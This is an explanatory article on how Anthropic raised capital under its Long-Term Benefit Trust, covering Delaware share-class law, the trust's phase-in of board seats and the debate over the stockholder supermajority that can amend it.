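# How Anthropic raised capital under its Long-Term Benefit Trust

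## Stock, votes and boards: the background

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that seven co-founders started in 2021. It develops the Claude family of AI models, and building such models is very expensive. Private investors supplied the company with well over $100 billion before it first sold stock to the public in November 2026, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In most companies that raise money this way, investors end up choosing most of the board of directors. At Anthropic, that power belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

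The arrangement depends on a few rules of corporate law, nearly all of them Delaware's, because Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated there.

### What a share carries

A share of stock ordinarily gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's value. The claim entitles the holder to a proportional part of any dividend and, if the company closes, of whatever remains after its debts are paid. Shareholders in a fast-growing company mostly hope to profit by selling their shares later at a higher price. Shareholders vote to elect directors and on a few large decisions, such as a merger. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the company's charter, a document filed with the state that sets the rights of each class of stock.

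Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a company's certificate of incorporation may create several classes of stock, each with its own financial rights and with full, limited or no voting power. A company can therefore sell nonvoting stock that carries nearly all the economic value and give votes to another class that carries almost none. A class's voting power may also depend on outside events, such as a date passing or a certain sum being raised, as long as the certificate clearly states how the event changes the vote. Anthropic's trust gained its board seats on a schedule of this kind.

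Delaware courts have upheld some unusual ways of dividing votes among stockholders. In *Colon v. Bumble* (2023), a stockholder of the dating-app company Bumble challenged a certificate that gave each share one vote, or ten if its owner was the company's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, or its financial backer, the investment firm Blackstone. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, found the provisions valid. Special voting stock also lets Mark Zuckerberg control Meta and one family control The New York Times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, saw both companies among the models for Anthropic's share classes.

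Non-voting stock keeps a vote in one situation, when an amendment to the certificate would adversely change the powers, preferences or special rights of its class. The Delaware Code then requires a separate vote of that class. The protection is narrow. Fox and Snap amended their certificates in 2022 to shield their officers from some lawsuits, and holders of non-voting stock in both companies argued that they were entitled to a separate class vote. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, rejected the argument because every stockholder had the right to sue officers, so it was not a special right of the non-voting class.

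### What the board does and who elects it

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors, not the stockholders, manages the business or directs those who do. In practice the board appoints the chief executive, approves large commitments and decides whether to issue new stock, and the executives handle the rest. A board acts by majority vote of the directors present at a valid meeting, so on a board of five, three directors who agree can decide any ordinary question.

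Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's guide to its own corporate law. Courts generally defer to the business decisions of directors who respect those duties. A director elected by one class of stock still owes them to the corporation and its stockholders, so the power to elect directors gives considerable influence over them but no right to give them orders.

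By default, stockholders elect the directors every year, and the candidates with the most votes win. If a company has 100 voting shares and five board seats, a holder of 51 shares can fill all five seats, leaving none for the holder of the other 49. A certificate may help minority holders by allowing cumulative voting, which lets a holder put all their votes on one candidate. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually also remove a director at any time without giving a reason.

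A certificate can depart from the default by giving one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors by itself. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. If a certificate gives three of five seats to a special class, the remaining stockholders cannot vote those three directors out because they dislike the directors' strategy, even if they are unanimous and own all of the company's economic value.

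### What venture investors ask for

Venture capital firms buy minority stakes in young private companies. If they held ordinary common stock, founders who kept most of the votes could elect every director and sell the company on bad terms, and the investors would have no public market in which to sell their shares. So they usually negotiate for three protections.

Preferred stock has financial rights that common stock lacks. The most important is normally the right to be repaid first. Suppose an investor pays $10 for 10% of a company that later sells for only $40. With common stock, the investor would receive $4. With a standard preference, the investor gets the full $10 back, and the common stockholders share the remaining $30. If the company sells for $300, the investor does better by converting to common stock and taking 10% of the price, or $30. Preferred stock may or may not carry votes.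 It commonly converts into common stock when the company lists on an exchange, which ends its special rights.

Investors also ask for a board seat that only their class of stock can fill, which guarantees them a director even if other shareholders hold most of the votes. Anthropic created such a seat for investors in its Series C and later rounds. One director out of five cannot decide a vote alone, but that director sees the company's plans and accounts and can argue before the board decides.

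Vetoes give investors much of the protection that a single board seat does not. The certificate lists actions that require the preferred stockholders' consent, typically selling the company, issuing stock that would rank ahead of theirs or changing their rights. Investors can use a veto to block a bad merger, but not to make the company do something, such as replace its chief executive or release a product sooner. For that they need a majority of the board.

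### Priced rounds, valuations and convertible notes

Private companies raise money in rounds, usually named Series A, Series B and so on. In a priced round, the company and its investors agree on a price per share, which implies a value for the whole company. If investors put in $10 and the company is valued at $100 after the investment, they own 10% of it. The $100 is the "post-money" valuation, and the $90 without the new cash is the "pre-money" valuation. The earlier owners keep all their shares, but those shares now make up 90% of the company, down from 100%, which is called dilution.

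A valuation extrapolates from the price of a small stake to the whole company. In this example, the $100 valuation comes from an investor paying $10 for a tenth of the company, often in preferred stock with protections that the other nine tenths do not have. The valuation determines how much of a company an investor's money buys, and at high valuations even an enormous sum buys a small share. Anthropic's Series H round of May 2026 raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), so the new investors bought about 6.7% of the company. With one vote per share and no special rights, investors with such a stake could not have elected a director on their own.

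A convertible note is a loan that turns into stock on agreed terms, often at the company's next priced round. It lets a company raise money before it and its investors agree on a valuation. Until the note converts, its holder is a lender and cannot vote for directors.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose certificate names one or more public benefits to promote. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit.

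Anthropic has described the form both as a permission and as a duty. When it announced its trust, it stressed the "legal latitude" that the form gives a board, for instance in deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company is "required to balance" the three interests. Both descriptions are accurate. Directors must balance the interests, but the statute does not set their relative weights, which leaves directors wide discretion. Two boards with the same certificate could therefore make opposite decisions about whether to release a profitable but possibly dangerous product.

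Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Directors have no duty under these provisions to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so customers, workers and members of the public cannot sue on that basis. For a listed company, the threshold is the lower of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. At the Series H valuation, 2% of Anthropic was worth roughly $19 billion, while at the public offering price of $83 a share, $2 million worth of stock is about 24,100 shares.

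A stockholder who meets the threshold will still find it hard to win, because the directors have met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must also report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, with objectives, standards and facts about its progress. It need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

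Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, stockholders elect and remove the directors of a public benefit corporation as they would those of any other company. A board may lawfully give up a large profit for the public good, but the stockholders may replace it at the next annual meeting with directors who will take the profit. Anthropic said it added a trust because the public benefit corporation form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone who represents it.

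### Purpose trusts

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds and manages property for the benefit of others, called the beneficiaries. If a parent leaves shares to a trustee for two children, the trustee must act in the children's interest, and the children can go to court if the trustee does not.

A purpose trust has an aim in place of beneficiaries, so there may be nobody to take a careless or disloyal trustee to court. Traditional trust law allowed such trusts mainly for charity, where public officials can police the trustees. In Delaware, a trust can be valid for any declared purpose that is possible to attain, charitable or not. The document that creates the trust can appoint someone to enforce it, and if nobody is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint a person. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, gave this person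 the title of "enforcer" and, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, a fiduciary's duties.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the company's trust is a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. The general public has no more standing to enforce such a trust than it has to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation. By default, a person who asks a court to appoint or remove an enforcer must have an interest in the trust's purpose beyond that of the public at large. The trust's terms may also reserve enforcement to particular people, so much depends on whom the drafters choose.

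Owners had put businesses under purpose trusts before. The Oregon State Bar's *2019 Or L Ch 162 report and law Stewardship Trusts* (2025) describes them as a tool for "steward-ownership", in which the people who make a company's decisions do not gain directly from higher profits and can consider its long-term health, its employees and other stakeholders. Owners have used such trusts in succession planning, so that the company carries on as before after they retire or die. Unlike a profitable family firm in that position, which may never need to sell another share, Anthropic needed to sell a great many.

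### Capital without control of the board

There are reasons to expect investors to accept such an arrangement. A buyer of 1% or even 7% of a company would not choose most of its directors anyway, and preferred stock, vetoes and a single board seat protect against many of the worst outcomes. Investors also buy stock in companies whose founders cannot lose a vote. But a controlling founder usually owns a large part of the company and gains or loses money along with the other shareholders, whereas the trustees are appointed because they have no financial interest in it. Investors also give up the power to act together. If the board sacrifices their returns, they cannot combine their votes to replace it, and no buyer can take control simply by acquiring their shares. They might respond by paying less, demanding other rights or declining to invest. Anthropic's financing since 2021 tests whether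 investors will supply very large sums to a company when they cannot choose most of its board.

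## 2021 to 2023: the first investors and the creation of the trust

When Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, before it had a product to sell, the investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect directors, taking some of the power over the board away from investors. Two years and two financing rounds later, the company turned the committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

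### Series A and the committee

Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A on May 28, 2021. It called itself an AI safety and research company and said it would spend the money on computing-heavy research into large AI systems that people can steer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The other investors listed in the article were James McClave of Infotech, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit.

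The list contains no venture capital firm. Tallinn and Moskovitz were prominent donors to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and such investors might welcome a check on commercial pressure. Their acceptance of the committee is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary fund would have accepted it.

The committee had no immediate effect on the first investors, because it was not due to elect a director until 2023. In September 2023, Anthropic published a full description of the trust and explained that it had used the interval to improve the legal structure, have advisers search it for weaknesses and look for suitable people.

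The company also changed its stated public benefit early on. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company's certificates of incorporation from copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. In the earliest version, from 2021, Anthropic committed to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaces this phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity".

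The new phrase drops the three fields of improvement and adds a time horizon. This might make it easier for directors to justify a decision that disadvantages present customers to avoid a distant catastrophe. But Delaware law gives directors so much discretion that the old wording would probably have allowed the same decision. The change matters more for the trust, which shares the company's purpose and has no beneficiaries whose interests could guide its trustees.

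### Series B and the FTX stake

Anthropic announced a $580 million Series B on April 29, 2022, when it had about 40 employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder and chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister investment firm Alameda Research, and the FTX executive Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In Anthropic's announcement, its president, Daniela Amodei, addressed governance only in general terms, saying the company was working on the "culture and governance" it would need as it grew.

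Fortune (2025) reported that FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. That sum equals 86% of the Series B and 71% of everything Anthropic had raised by then. *FTX Estate Can Sell Near 8% Stake in AI StartUp Anthropic* (2024) dates the investment to 2021, some months before the company announced the round. Like some of the Series A investors, Bankman-Fried had motives besides profit. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and pays close attention to threats to human survival, and he funded several efforts to reduce the danger from AI.

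FTX was by far Anthropic's largest investor, but its shares carried no votes, so it had no part in electing the company's directors. Ordinary non-voting shares were enough to keep its investment from giving it control, a year before the trust received any stock.

The separation mattered when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its stake passed to a bankruptcy estate, which had to raise cash for the exchange's customers and other creditors. If the shares had carried votes, the estate could have voted in Anthropic's elections for more than a year and then offered those votes for sale. The stake was too small to fill a board seat alone, but it might have affected the outcome of a close vote.

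In February 2024 the bankruptcy court allowed the FTX estate to sell its stake in Anthropic, then about 7.84% of the company. The estate first agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi, bought 16.6 million of these shares for $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street bought 3.3 million for $100 million. Funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. The estate later sold its last 15 million shares at about $30 each, for more than $450 million, according to Haqshanas's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*.

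The two sales together brought in more than $1.3 billion, about 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. The first two-thirds of the stake sold for $884 million, which Fortune gives as the price of the whole stake. The buyers paid $30 a share, which valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion, seven or eight months before the trust was due to gain the right to elect most of the board.

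### Series C and the Class T stock

The Series C brought in more conventional investors. Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led the $450 million round, and Anthropic named Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures among the other participants. Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (May 23, 2023), a notice from Spark's law firm, also lists Menlo Ventures. These were professional funds and large technology companies, so their decision to invest is a better test of the governance plan than the Series A was.

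When the round closed, Anthropic changed its certificate of incorporation to create the Class T stock, which only the trust may hold, and a board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill. Not all of the new investors gained a say in filling that seat. Stein-Perlman observed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, his 2024 notes on the documents he had obtained, that some Series C shares carry votes and others do not. He could not work out from public information which investors held which kind.

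The Class T stock exists to give the trustees the power to elect and remove certain directors. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described its financial claim as very small, because the shares were few and had limited economic rights. In its October 2026 S-1, Anthropic said the stock has no economic rights. The trustees therefore have no dividend or sale price to protect when they vote.

The trust, as holder of the Class T stock, would at first elect one of the board's five members, then two and finally three. Once it could elect three, holders of voting preferred stock would elect one of the other two directors, and holders of voting common stock would elect the other. Until then, the directors whom other stockholders had elected could outvote the trust's.

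### The funding milestone

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and that milestones of time and money would govern the pace. The certificate contains the exact rule for the last stage. A comment under Stein-Perlman's notes quotes its definition of the "Final Phase-In Date", which is the earlier of two dates:

- the close of business on May 24, 2027; or
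- eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion in total.

The first date, in May 2027, was four years and a day after the announcement of the Series C, which matches the public promise. Stein-Perlman's reading of the certificate confirms that the second date applied. He dated the trust's second seat to July 2024, and its third seat and the final phase-in to November. For the phase-in to finish before May 2027, Anthropic must have reached $6 billion. The board would have determined this eight months before the final phase-in, in March 2024, the month in which Amazon invested a further $2.75 billion.

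Raising money thus brought forward by about two and a half years the day investors lost the ability to elect most of the board. If Anthropic had stopped at $5.9 billion, the trust would have waited until May 2027 for its majority. At $6 billion, it would have waited only eight months from the board's determination.

A company that raises several large rounds of venture capital tends to end up with a board full of investors, but Anthropic's schedule worked the other way. An investor who disliked the trust could delay it only by not investing, and other investors could supply the money instead. The founders also faced a trade-off, because each new round gave the company more computing power but hastened the end of the period when stockholders elected most of the directors. The sitting directors had some influence over the timing, since the eight months began only when they made their determination.

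Anthropic justified the gradual phase-in by arguing that a young firm often works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, while a mature one affects more people and needs stronger checks. Money raised is a rough proxy for that growth, because much of it pays for the computing power that larger models require. Under the rule, a company that grew more slowly would have kept its simple governance for longer.

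The $6 billion milestone stopped working as a proxy early in Anthropic's fundraising. The company's first three rounds raised about $1.15 billion, less than a fifth of that amount, so a trust majority may have looked distant in May 2023. But Anthropic went on to raise well over $100 billion privately, more than nine-tenths of it after passing $6 billion. Later investors could not speed up or slow down a transfer that had already taken place or had a fixed date. They bought their shares knowing that the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, or would have it within months.

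Having the right to elect directors also did not mean that the trust had already elected any. Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quoted a report by the news site Vox that the trust would elect its first director in the fall of 2023. The trust did not announce one until May 2024.

### What the trust may know and when

The trust has two further powers that apply between elections. The first is a right to advance notice of certain steps that could significantly change the company's business or organization. For example, from July 2024 the certificate required five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with half or more of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman thought he might have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he said he did not know what downsides that would have for the company.

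A right to notice is much weaker than the vetoes that preferred stockholders commonly negotiate, because it does not let the trustees block a transaction. They can object, and they can use their power over their own directors, but that power had little effect on a vote while those directors were a minority. Once the trust can fill three of the five seats, five days' notice is more useful, because trustees who act fast enough could replace directors before the transaction goes ahead.

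The trustees' second power is to request, under an agreement with the company, any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or when the expense or effort would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than any benefit to the trust. Trustees who want to know whether a model is dangerous would have a strong claim to the company's test results. But a dispute over what is "reasonably appropriate" could take time, and the company would hold the documents in the meantime.

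### Trustees and those who can sue them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took a year:

- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trust
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a development charity
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
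- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports effective altruism projects

A Delaware trust institution also serves as "administrative trustee". Its few narrow duties are meant to keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts, and it has no part in choosing directors.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office vote on who serves next. Before making an appointment, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they need not follow them. Morley and colleagues compared this to how directors of a non-profit hospital choose their successors. They argued that short terms make trustees accountable because each regularly faces the judgment of the others. This is a check on an idle or erratic trustee, but it would do less about five trustees who shared the same mistaken view, since they would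 be reappointing one another.

Someone other than the trustees must therefore be able to hold them to the trust's terms. The drafters gave that role to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of the company for long enough. The lawyers' article does not specify the required percentage or period.

The company and its larger, longer-standing stockholders are the ones who can take the trustees to court, which is slightly odd because the trust exists on the grounds that stockholders' interests and the public's may diverge. Stein-Perlman at first suspected that investors could use enforcement to undermine the trust. He later wrote, in a comment on his notes, that someone independent of Anthropic had told him the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this.

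The strength of that reassurance depends on the trust's rules. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the trust must ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. Another commenter asked whether this requires the trustees to make sure the company earns a profit. If it did, stockholders could sue trustees whose directors had sacrificed too much revenue. If the trustees need only weigh profit against the public benefit, as the company's directors do, such a suit would be much harder to win. The answer is in the trust agreement, which was still not public on October 7, 2026 (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). For the first three years, outsiders had to rely on what Anthropic and its lawyers chose to describe.

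### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

Anthropic based its case on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that affect people who never agreed to it, such as pollution. Customers, workers and suppliers can often bargain with a company for terms that reflect what they gain or lose, but the general public has no contract with the company and no vote for its directors. The ordinary rules of corporate law also push a board to put stockholders' returns first.

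In most industries, regulation and social norms bring companies' interests somewhat closer to the public's. Anthropic argued that AI was advancing too fast for them to keep up, and that its effects on outsiders might be larger than those of any earlier technology. The company cited national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, along with great benefits to health and safety. A board that answered only to stockholders might rush to release a model before testing it for catastrophic risks or protecting it from theft by a foreign state.

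This is a reasonable argument against leaving the choice of directors entirely to stockholders, but a less complete one for involving five trustees. The public does not elect them, and they choose their own successors. Having no financial interest removes one source of bias, but it also means they lose no money if they are inattentive. Anthropic relied mainly on selecting thoughtful people with relevant expertise and on having the trustees reappraise one another every year.

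The company also reassured investors, saying that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in everyday decisions because safety research requires advanced models, which require revenue. It did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, but the structure does not enforce that expectation. Directors elected by the trust vote on prices, hiring and fundraising as other directors do.

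In STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a talk at Stanford University, a speaker from Anthropic said it was "a normal company" that issued equity and sold products, but that it had some legal protection if it held back a future model over doubts about safety. In a traditional corporation, the speaker said, unhappy shareholders would pose a much bigger risk. The speaker called this protection imperfect and presented the trust as an addition to it.

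John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gave a similar account of the company's motives. They had designed and drafted the trust, and the S-1 lists Wilson Sonsini as the company's counsel. Their article is good evidence of the trust's terms and the thinking behind them. They were judging their own work when they considered whether the trust would restrain the company in a crisis, and they made only a modest claim, calling the trust an experiment.

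Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example to others. If investors could easily undo the trust, it would fail when a great deal of money was at stake, but if nobody could change it, the company could not fix any mistakes in an untried design. The trust's designers settled on a supermajority provision, which lets a large enough share of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

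## How stockholders could change the trust without its consent

Anthropic announced the supermajority provision in September 2023 but did not say how large the majority had to be. Outsiders learned the figures in June 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman published his notes on the certificate of incorporation. By then he had started a public argument about whether the provision left the trust with any real power.

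### Three ways to amend the trust

The trust's powers come from the certificate of incorporation, the trust agreement and a few contracts between the trust and the company. Morley and colleagues wrote that all of these documents use one procedure for amendments that could materially alter the trust or its rights. It allows an amendment in three cases:

- the trustees and the stockholders consent
- the trustees and the directors consent, provided that the trustees cannot yet elect a majority of the directors
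- a supermajority of stockholders approves, whether or not the trustees consent

Anthropic said in its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that it expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree to most adjustments to the trust.

Until the phase-in ended in November 2024, trustees and directors could amend the trust between themselves. After that, every significant amendment needed stockholders' votes. The lawyers did not explain this cut-off. A likely reason is that trustees who choose most of the board could replace any director who resisted them and then enlarge their own powers.

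Anthropic and its lawyers both called the stockholders' power to act alone a failsafe, but they stressed different dangers. Anthropic wanted to be able to correct an untried design. The lawyers wrote that the provision also guards against the trustees' actions and protects stockholders' interests. Neither account limits the power to one of these uses, so stockholders could use the same vote to repair a trust whose members had stopped doing their job or to punish trustees because the directors they chose had held back a profitable model.

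Both accounts also said that the required supermajority would grow. Anthropic reasoned that experience would reduce the need for changes, while mistakes would become more serious as the technology grew more powerful.

### The Transfer Approval Threshold

The certificate calls the required vote the Transfer Approval Threshold, which Stein-Perlman quoted in full in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One requires separate approval from the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock and the holders of all other voting preferred stock. The other combines the votes of all shares that can vote on ordinary company matters.

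Neither count includes non-voting preferred stock. The general count also excludes any votes attached to the Class T stock, so the trust cannot use those votes to oppose a change. The required percentages rose in November 2025, a year after the final phase-in.

| Whose approval | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Group count (all three needed)** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | more than 50% | at least 75% |
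| Series A preferred stock | more than 50% | at least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | more than 50% | at least 75% |
| **General count** | | |
| All general voting power | at least 75% | at least 85% |

These figures fit Anthropic's public description poorly. The company had said the required supermajorities would increase as the trust's power phased in. In the certificate, the requirement stays the same while the trust goes from one seat to three, and rises only once, a year later. Until then, the group count does not require a supermajority of any group. Stein-Perlman wrote that if Anthropic had meant these thresholds, its description was "odd and misleading", though he acknowledged that it might have meant different ones in the trust agreement.

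The delay gave stockholders a year, from November 2024 to November 2025, to see how the trust would use its right to elect most of the board while they could still change the trust under the easier rule.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, not Anthropic's, to show how differently the two counts work. Of a company's 100 stockholder votes, the founders hold 30, other common stockholders (mostly employees) hold 20, Series A investors hold 15 and other voting preferred investors hold 35.

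| Group | Votes held | Votes needed until November 2025 | Votes needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 30 | more than 15 | 22.5 |
| Series A | 15 | more than 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Other voting preferred | 35 | more than 17.5 | 26.25 |
| Other common | 20 | none | none |
| **Total, group count** | 100 | just over 40 | 56.25 |
| **Total, general count** | 100 | 75 | 85 |

Under the earlier rule, holders of just over 40 votes could have reached the threshold, fewer than it takes to win an ordinary vote. Under the later rule they would need 56.25, still far below the 85 that the general count requires. However, the votes must include enough from every group. If everyone except the Series A investors wanted a change, their 85 votes would be exactly enough to pass the general count, but they would fail the group count because one group had refused.

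Employees are in the opposite position. The group count includes common stock only if a founder holds it, so all 20 employee votes could go against a change without affecting the result. In the general count, those 20 votes could block a change under the later rule, since they leave only 80 in favor. If employees had joined the company because of its mission and wanted to defend the trust, their votes would protect it only when the founders or one of the investor groups had also refused to support the change.

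Opponents of a change have to defeat both counts, because either one is enough to approve it. Under the later rule, the founders can defeat both by withholding just over 15 of their 30 votes, and the other preferred investors can do so by withholding just over 15 of their 35. The Series A investors can veto the group count, but their 15 votes are just short of what they need to block the general count.

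In this example, investors cannot change the trust if the founders all oppose the change, because investors and employees together have only 70 of the 100 votes. But fundraising can reduce the founders' share. If the company sells new voting preferred stock carrying another 100 votes, the founders hold 30 votes out of 200, or 15%, and everyone else together holds exactly the 85% that the general count requires. If the company sells non-voting preferred stock instead, the founders keep 30% of the votes, however much money it raises. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so their large investments did not reduce the founders' share of the votes.

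The Series A investors have a more durable veto over the group count, because it depends only on their own class. Holders of more than half the stock from that $124 million round could still use it after Anthropic had raised many billions from others. These investors might be sympathetic to the trust, but the veto would pass to a buyer of their Series A shares.

### The board's vote

According to Stein-Perlman, amending the certificate's provisions on the Class T stock requires the approval of at least 75% of the board as well as the stockholder vote.

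On a board of five, that means four directors. While the trust could elect only one director, the other four could approve an amendment without that director's support. Once the trust had two directors, at least one of them had to agree, and once it had three, at least two did. The trustees can also remove the directors they have elected, so if they acted in time, they could replace one who was about to vote against them. That would come close to giving them a veto.

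According to loops, a writer on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats by October 2026, and the trust could fill four of them. If the 75% rule still applied, six of the seven directors on a full board would have to approve an amendment, including at least three of the trust's four.

This protection works only if the trust fills its seats. If a board has four serving directors and the trust elected only one of them, the other three make up exactly 75%. If the rule counts only serving directors, those three could approve an amendment on their own.

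Stein-Perlman thought that once the trust had elected three directors, the board vote would protect it well against changes to the certificate. He was less confident about the trust agreement, which might allow stockholders to act without the board.

### The argument over whether the trust was powerless

Stein-Perlman published his best-known criticism, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, on May 27, 2024, before he had seen the certificate. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had mentioned supermajorities but given no percentages, and a few large investors might hold enough shares to reach them. He named Amazon and Google as possibilities, before it was publicly known that neither had votes.

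He argued that the provision could weaken the trust even if stockholders never used it. Trustees might avoid an unwelcome decision if they believed they would lose their powers for making it. The trust could then appear to work for years without restraining the company when its commercial interests conflicted with its mission.

He also treated the secrecy itself as evidence. Anthropic had little reason not to replace the word "supermajority" with a percentage, he argued, unless the percentage made the trust look weak. He asked the company to publish the trust agreement and to promise to announce any changes to it. Failing that, he suggested, it could let an auditor read the agreement and report on it. He objected to being unable to tell how much power other people had over the trustees, but he accepted that they might need some, and he did not ask for a stronger trust.

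One commenter said that calling the trust "powerless" was a "huge overstatement" and proposed using the word only if investors could trivially stop the trust from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority vote. The commenter put the chance of that below 5%. Another thought the chance that the trust was powerless was probably above 10%, high enough to justify the post. The first commenter compared the trust to an American president, whose veto is a real power even though Congress can sometimes override it. Someone replied that a president facing a disciplined supermajority in Congress has no effective veto.

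OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reversed the decision after nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Some commenters concluded that the directors' legal power had been worthless. The defender of the trust answered that prediction markets had often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50%, so the dismissal might have succeeded under slightly different circumstances. A critic objected that those odds reflected how little traders knew about the negotiations, and that the board might have been certain to lose from the start. Anthropic's trustees might also have to back down if the company's staff threatened to leave, even if no stockholder vote could change the trust.

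The thresholds that emerged a month later support part of each side's case. On the invented company's numbers, a change needed just over 40% of the votes until November 2025, less than the simple majority in the commenter's test. But investors could not supply those votes alone, because the group count required the founders' consent. Founders and investors acting together are a more serious threat to the trust than investors alone. The founders created the trust and might be expected to protect it, but they include the chief executive and president, whose decisions the trust's directors oversee. If those directors tried to dismiss a founder, founders and investors might well take the same side.

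The commenters also disagreed about what the secrecy meant. One suggested that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic was hiding them from people who feared a repeat of the turmoil at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the trust's independence and said that some investors disliked it. The same commenter expected the major investors to know the details anyway. That seems likely, since a large investor can ask to see the terms before investing. If so, secrecy mostly kept the public, which the trust was supposed to serve, from judging how strong the trust was. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, thought that few governance structures are very effective and that outsiders should expect a mediocre one until they see substantial evidence otherwise.

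### Lawsuits and hostile buyers

The commenters also discussed Stein-Perlman's suspicion that stockholders could undermine the trust through their right to enforce it. One guessed that this right let stockholders stop the trustees from departing from the trust's goals. Unlike a supermajority vote, it would not let them rewrite the trust's terms. The commenter was unsure whether the right might also let them dissolve the trust, and only the trust agreement could settle the matter.

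Another commenter imagined an investor who thought Anthropic's safety commitments were holding down its profits. The investor would buy enough shares to reach the supermajority, put profit-seeking managers in charge, wait for the share price to rise, and then sell. The commenter guessed that Anthropic was trying to deter this kind of takeover when it let only long-standing stockholders enforce the trust.

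That requirement would not deter a raider from voting to change the trust, since the published definition of the Transfer Approval Threshold does not say how long a stockholder must have owned the shares. The sizes and kinds of votes required protect the trust better. Under the later rule, a buyer would need 85% of all general voting power, which in the invented example is impossible unless some founders sell or cooperate. Winning the founders' group vote by buying shares is even harder, because the group includes common stock only while a founder holds it. Any share a founder sells drops out of the count, so the buyer would still need the votes of founders who had kept most of the group's remaining shares.

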